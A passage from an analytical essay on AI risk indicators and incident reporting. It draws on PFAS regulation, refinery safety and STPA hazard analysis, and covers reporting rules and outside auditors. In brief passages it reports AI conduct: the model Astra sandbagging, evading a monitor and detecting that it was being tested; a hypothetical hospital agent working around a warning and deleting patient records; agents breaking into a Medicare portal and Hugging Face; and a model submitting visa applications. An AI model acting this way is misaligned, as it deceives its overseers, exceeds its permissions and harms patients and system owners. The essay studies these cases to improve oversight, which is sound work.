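A legal label helped determine whether anyone outside the chemical companies tested PFAS, a large family of long-lasting chemicals used in non-stick pans, stain-resistant fabrics and firefighting foam. 3M made one of them, PFOA, and sold it to DuPont, which used it to make Teflon. In the 1970s, 3M found PFAS in its workers' blood. By the 1980s, DuPont knew that PFOA had passed from a pregnant worker to her baby and had reached drinking water near its plant in West Virginia. The public learned little of this until DuPont's internal documents came out in a lawsuit around 2000.

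The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 was meant to give the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) control over dangerous chemicals, but it let companies go on selling about 60,000 substances already on the market, including PFOA, without new safety tests. The act classed these substances as "existing" chemicals, a label based on when they came into use, not on whether they were safe. Before the EPA could order tests, it generally needed evidence that a chemical might be harmful or that many people were exposed to it, and the companies held much of that evidence.

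The law required companies to report information that pointed to a "substantial risk", but each company had to decide for itself whether its findings met that description. In 2005 DuPont agreed, without admitting liability, to a $16.5 million settlement over EPA allegations that it had failed to report what it knew about PFOA. 3M paid $1.5 million the next year over late reports that it had found in an audit of its own files. Both sums were tiny for companies of that size. Congress changed the law in 2016 so that the EPA must review existing chemicals and can order tests more easily.

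California's AI law has a weakness similar to that of the old reporting rule, because the developer is the first to judge whether a model's deception was serious enough to report.

### Which AI measures resemble an injury rate?

An AI measure resembles an injury rate if it tracks frequent, fairly small harms and a company can improve it without making a catastrophe less likely. Such a measure is still useful for tracking those smaller harms, just as BP's injury rate reflected a real drop in injuries. But it is a mistake to treat it as evidence about the risk of a catastrophe.

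| AI measure | Closest measure in a refinery | Why |
|---|---|---|
| How often a chatbot invents facts | Injury rate | Frequent errors, with little bearing on loss of control |
| How often it refuses to write hateful jokes | Injury rate | A model can improve at this and still help with a cyberattack |
| Number of incidents in the news | Injury rate | Mostly small harms, and nobody knows the total number of uses |
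| Attempts by agents to get round a restriction | Tier 3 | One barrier failed or came under pressure |
| Share of planted misbehaviour that a monitor misses | Tier 4 | A test of whether the alarm works |
| Overdue fixes from earlier incidents | Tier 4 | A known gap that is still open |

A refusal rate can belong in either group, depending on which requests it covers. Refusing to write a hateful joke has little to do with catastrophe, but refusing to help someone make a nerve agent is one of the barriers against it. If a company averages the two into a single rate, thousands of easy refusals could hide a serious weakness in handling the dangerous requests.

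In the hospital case, an agent with more permission than its job required and an untested backup would both be Tier 4 findings. The agent's decision to work around the warning on the folder would be Tier 3. The hospital could have counted all three before any patient was harmed.

AI companies already have some measures of this kind. OpenAI, for example, tested whether a monitor could catch Astra sandbagging, and the monitor failed so often that a refinery alarm with the same failure rate would clearly need repair.

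The comparison with refineries has limits. Engineers understood the hazard at Texas City well. The liquid was known to burn, and in 1994 an overfilled distillation tower had released hydrocarbons at another company's refinery in Wales. Nobody has seen an AI catastrophe from beginning to end, so even a careful hazard analysis can only suggest which barriers would matter most. A refinery may also run the same tower for decades, but AI companies replace their models within months, so a company may be using a different system by the time it has enough data to see a trend.

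Unlike a gauge in a chemical plant, a model can also behave differently when it is being measured. Astra sometimes detected that it was being tested, so a low count of attempts to get round restrictions could mean that it makes few attempts in general, or only when it detects that it is being watched.

If refineries, with known hazards and decades of accident data, have not shown that their indicators predict disasters, AI companies are unlikely to do so soon. AI companies can still use their indicators as a list of things to repair. BP, for example, had good reason to fix the broken gauge on a tower full of flammable liquid, even without a proven statistical link between broken gauges and explosions.

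## How can testing and reporting depend less on the label?

Engineers can look for faults like BP's broken gauge without first deciding whether the resulting accident would count as a bug, misuse or sabotage. Several proposals would apply the same approach to AI by having companies work out what could happen, or report what did happen, before anyone chooses a label. All of them take time and money, and there is still little evidence that they work for AI.

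### A reliable agent can still be unsafe

Engineers call a part reliable if it nearly always does what its specification requires. Dobbe argues that safety depends on how all the parts and people work together.

In the hospital case, every part could be reliable and pass its own test, and the patient would still get penicillin. The agent frees storage when asked, the server deletes what it is told to delete, and the prescribing software displays any allergies it finds on file.

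According to *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), most accidents in complex software systems start with unsafe interactions and inadequate control rather than a broken component. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) argue in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI* that an AI model may likewise operate exactly as its developers trained it to and still help to cause a disaster. A company that investigates only malfunctions could miss such a case.

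### From a loss back to its causes

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding these interactions. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed it, and engineers use it in aviation, rail and car manufacturing. Analysts work through five things in order. For the hospital, they might be:

1. **Losses**, the outcomes that people want to prevent. A patient comes to harm.
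2. **Hazards**, states of the system that lead to a loss if conditions are bad enough. A doctor is prescribing while the patient's allergy record is missing.
3. **The control structure**, a map of who directs what and what information comes back. The developer limits what the agent can do, the administrator gives it tasks and permissions, the agent sends commands to the server, a technician restores backups, and the doctor prescribes. Logs, warnings and patient files carry information back.
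4. **Unsafe control actions**, the ways in which each of those instructions could create a hazard.
5. **Loss scenarios**, the reasons why each unsafe action might happen.

For the fourth step, analysts consider the same four possibilities for every instruction:

| Control action | Doesn't happen | Happens when it shouldn't | Wrong time or order | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent deletes a folder | The upgrade fails for lack of space | The folder holds patient records | The backup hasn't finished | The agent goes on after freeing enough space |
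| Administrator stops the agent | The administrator has gone home | The agent is halfway through moving files | The records are already gone | The agent resumes before anyone checks its work |

The familiar labels appear only in the last step, as competing explanations for the same action. The agent might delete the records because the folder has an uninformative name, which would be a malfunction. It might know what the folder holds and work around the warning, which would be misalignment. An employee with a grudge might have told it to delete them, which would be malicious use. The analysts record all three explanations and look for protections against each, so they don't have to choose one in advance.

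They can also turn each hazard into a rule, in this case that nobody should prescribe without an allergy record. One way to follow it is to have the prescribing software warn the doctor when the record is missing, instead of showing an empty list that looks like "no allergies". This warning would have protected the patient no matter why the agent deleted the folder. Neither an engineer fixing the agent nor a team that suspends accounts would be likely to think of it.

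Two cases show why it helps to start with the loss rather than the label. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent working on a health research task got into non-public data on Australia's Medicare portal, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). That October, Diaz (2026) reported in *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data to unapproved AI* that an employee had given patient data to an AI tool the hospital system had not approved. A company would probably label the first case misalignment and the second misuse. In both cases, data reached a system that shouldn't have it, so someone who started with that loss would study both.

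### What analysts found when they tried it on AI companies

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies the method to a research agent that an AI company runs internally, with access to the company's secret code. The analysis focuses on one loss (the code leaving the company) and one of 18 hazards.

The causes identified were of very different kinds. A software bug might stop the company from wiping the agent's memory between tasks, or staff might notice a leak but delay shutting the agent down because managers wanted the research finished. The bug is a malfunction, while the delay comes from competitive pressure and so looks more like a structural risk. A company that sorted its risks by label would probably assign these to different people, and might not assign the second to anyone.

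Barrett and colleagues compiled a general list of ways people could lose control of an AI system. They expected timing to be especially difficult, because an AI system may act so fast that its supervisors' correct order to stop arrives too late. They studied only a simple arrangement, in which people supervise a process that contains AI, and left out groups of AI agents, systems that improve themselves and people with bad intentions. Leaving out bad intentions partly defeats the purpose of relying less on labels, since analysts who exclude misuse at the start have already chosen a label. Mylius avoids the word "accident" so that the analysis can also cover deliberate misuse.

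Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA and two related methods to an imaginary AI company, which they pieced together from real companies' safety frameworks, other public documents and the law. They found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. The public documents described monitoring and access controls in some detail, but did not say who was responsible for four important jobs:

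- reporting incidents
- assessing catastrophic risk and summarising it every quarter
- deciding the policy on who and what gets access
- pausing or restricting the use of a model

The documents named someone who could expand a model's use, but nobody who could reduce it. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have someone who can, without saying so. Outsiders can't tell whether they do, which is a particular problem for legally required risk assessments.

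None of these analyses used a company's internal records, and none showed that the method had prevented any harm. The best evidence of results that Mylius cites comes from a Google trial on the reliability of its online services. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects, and an analysis done earlier "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". That is little work for the benefit if the estimate is right, but the estimate was made in hindsight, and the trial wasn't about AI catastrophes.

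### The cost of being thorough

The amount of work grows quickly with the size of the system. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) gives the example of a small system with five components and 20 control actions:

20 control actions × 4 ways to be unsafe × 4 scenarios each = 320 loss scenarios

An AI company's full set of agents, monitors, code reviewers and managers would produce far more. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* identifies cost as the main obstacle, not doubt about the method's value. Language models could do some of the work, since STPA breaks it into small, well-defined tasks. But the paper also finds hazards in such a tool. For example, someone could tamper with a system's description to steer the analysis away from a danger.

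Carlucci and colleagues warn that different analysts working from the same documents would plausibly draw different control structures and find different hazards. A company that wanted a reassuring result could therefore probably get one, though the written steps would make it easier for a critic to see where in the analysis it did so.

Mylius suggests starting with one threat and one or two people, who could learn the method within a few weeks if they already work in system safety. The company would then compare their findings with its existing list of risks and track the cost. This seems a sensible way to decide whether to continue, because a trial that found nothing new would be a good reason to stop.

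### Report by severity, whatever the cause

STPA is mainly a way to look for problems in advance. After something has gone wrong, a reporting rule can avoid relying on the label by using the severity of the event instead. American aviation works roughly this way. McGregor and colleagues describe two tiers, "accidents", which involve death, injury or enough damage, and less serious "incidents". Accidents must always be reported, but reporting an incident is voluntary unless an authority demands it. A crash counts as an accident whether the engine failed or the pilot made a mistake.

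The EU's definition of a serious AI incident is fairly close to this. But it requires actual harm, as does most of California's definition, so it leaves out near misses such as the restored folder.

A rule could cover potential severity as well, by asking what would probably have happened if the last safeguard had failed. Without the backup, a doctor might have killed a patient, so the hospital would report the deletion. The drawback is that almost any fault could kill someone if enough other things went wrong too, and companies would have to guess which ones matter. Suppose a company has 1,000 faults a year, of which 20 could really have been severe. Its staff recognise 90% of those 20 and wrongly flag 5% of the rest:

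| | Faults | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Could have been severe | 20 | 18 |
| Could not have been severe | 980 | 49 |
| Total | 1,000 | 67 |

Nearly three-quarters of the 67 reports would be false alarms, but a regulator could still read them all. At the same error rates, a million faults would produce 67,000 reports, too many for a regulator to read.

It may work better to list events that anyone can recognise, such as an agent entering a computer system without permission or altering its own logs. Nobody would need to know the agent's motive or estimate how many people might have died. The break-in at Hugging Face would have matched both examples, although nobody was hurt.

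The US government has informally moved in this direction. In October 2026 President Trump's AI task force told companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) traced the task force's first action to a case in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, according to a State Department spokesman. It is much easier to establish that a model under test sent a form to a real government office than to say what catastrophic risk a visa application poses or whether the model malfunctioned.

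A list of events might still leave out a new kind of failure, but a company can't avoid reporting a listed event by describing its cause differently.

### Reporting near misses in confidence

Aviation has another way to learn about events that did no harm. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system through which pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others can report safety problems, including their own mistakes. NASA removes identifying details before it shares the reports. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly, but not for crimes or accidents.

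In California and the EU, companies are responsible for reporting AI incidents, so a manager can stop a report by calling the incident a bug. If a hospital technician could report directly to an independent body, the manager's label would matter much less.

Health care has begun something similar. Taylor (2026) reported in August, in *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*, that ECRI, a patient-safety organisation, had opened its network to health care providers' reports of AI errors and risks. A hospital could use such a network to share what it learned from the restored folder. It would probably reveal little about tests inside AI companies.

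Confidential reporting would be harder in AI than in aviation. Thousands of crews fly the same kinds of aircraft, so a report without names can be anonymous. Only a handful of companies train the most powerful models, so a report about agents that escaped from a hacking test might identify the company and even the team. Voluntary reports also can't show how common a problem is, since an increase may only mean that more people are willing to report. They are more useful for finding out how things go wrong.

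### Flaws that outsiders find

Software companies have long invited outsiders to report security weaknesses, and often pay for the reports. McGregor and colleagues point to the public catalogue of these weaknesses, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures system, which treats a known weakness separately from an event in which it exposes somebody's data. A company can therefore fix a weakness before it does any damage.

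*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) calls for AI companies to accept reports about a much broader range of flaws, including safety problems that aren't security holes. It proposes a standard report form, legal protection for researchers who follow agreed rules, and a way to send a report to every company it may concern, since a trick that works on one company's model often works on others.

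Outsiders were the first to report that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and posted on the German wiki. A broad reporting channel would let people report odd behaviour without having to present it as a security hole to get attention.

The main drawback is that someone has to sort the reports. A chatbot with a billion users will attract many complaints from people who just dislike an answer, and a standard form won't prevent that. Outsiders also can't test models that a company uses only internally, and some of the worst incidents began with such models.

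### Testing without a list

A company could also set aside part of its testing for risks outside its named categories. If it had 100 days of expert testing before a release, it might spend 90 on the categories and let the experts use the other 10 to look for anything that worried them. The split would be a guess at first, but the company could adjust it after a few releases by comparing what each kind of testing found.

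Yu and colleagues found that hardly any safety benchmarks test for dangers nobody had anticipated, which is a reason to make testing depend less on the label. But testers' doubts are of limited use unless those doubts can hold up a release, as the sycophantic GPT-4o update showed. OpenAI later changed its rules to allow this.

Testers could also use STPA to decide where to look. Mylius says the loss scenarios in STPA may reveal whole areas of risk that a company has not listed. Using STPA would make the search less haphazard, though it would take up some of the ten days.

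### Why companies should keep their categories

Companies also have good reasons to keep categories. They can't test for everything, and biological weapons deserve more of their attention than rude jokes. Even Mylius, who argues for a more systematic search, thinks a company that has identified a particularly dangerous hazard should concentrate on preventing it before trying to cover everything.

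Categories also make thresholds possible. OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra because its framework already had a threshold for cybersecurity and a rule to go with it. A general duty to "look out for danger" probably wouldn't have had the same effect, because somebody would have had to argue, while competing with other companies, that this particular danger was bad enough to justify a pause.

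A specific promise is also easier to check. If a company promises to run a virology test before each release, outsiders can see whether it published a score, whereas a company that promises to consider all serious risks can write a long document and claim to have done so. Mylius cites the *Nimrod Review*, a British inquiry into the loss of a Royal Air Force aircraft in Afghanistan, for the lesson that safety analysis has to lead to action. An analysis with 320 scenarios could easily go unused.

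It is probably best to use categories only for deciding when a model must be held back, and to report events whether or not they fit a category. A company can keep a short list of thresholds and still report every unauthorised break-in by its agents. If something that isn't on the list keeps appearing in the reports, the company has grounds to add a category that it might otherwise never learn was missing.

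### What the new outside auditors will examine

The largest test of outside checking so far is about to begin in the United States. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of protection the accord sets out. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed on dates in December.

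| Layer | What it must do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, and keep them from getting into systems in unintended ways | Plan by 31 December 2026, minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes problems | 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor | Assess whether the controls work | Hired by 31 December 2026, with no date for finishing |
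| Independent board committee | Oversee the other three and receive their reports | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The accord covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, much like OpenAI's own categories. It also covers models that hack or enter systems in unintended ways. This category describes an event regardless of its cause, so an auditor could examine the Hugging Face break-in under it without deciding whether the break-in was a malfunction.

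The auditor's job is to assess whether a company's controls work, so the audit may not reveal missing controls. If a company has no control for emotional dependence on chatbots, the auditor has none to assess. The White House's December statement described the job more broadly, as monitoring "model safety", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. What auditors examine will depend largely on which description the contracts follow. The companies also have to hire their auditors a month before their minimum standards are due, so an auditor may start work before the standards are agreed.

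The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. Each company chooses its own auditors, who report to a committee of its board. Their reports could still be worthwhile, because directors who receive a written warning will find it harder to say later that they didn't know.

An auditor could test the labels by reclassifying a random sample of closed bug reports. Suppose a company closed 10,000 reports in a year, and 30 of them described an agent working around a restriction. A sample of 200 would have a 45% chance of including at least one of the 30, and a sample of 1,000 would have a 96% chance. If each report took 15 minutes to read, the larger sample would take 250 hours, or about six weeks of one person's time.
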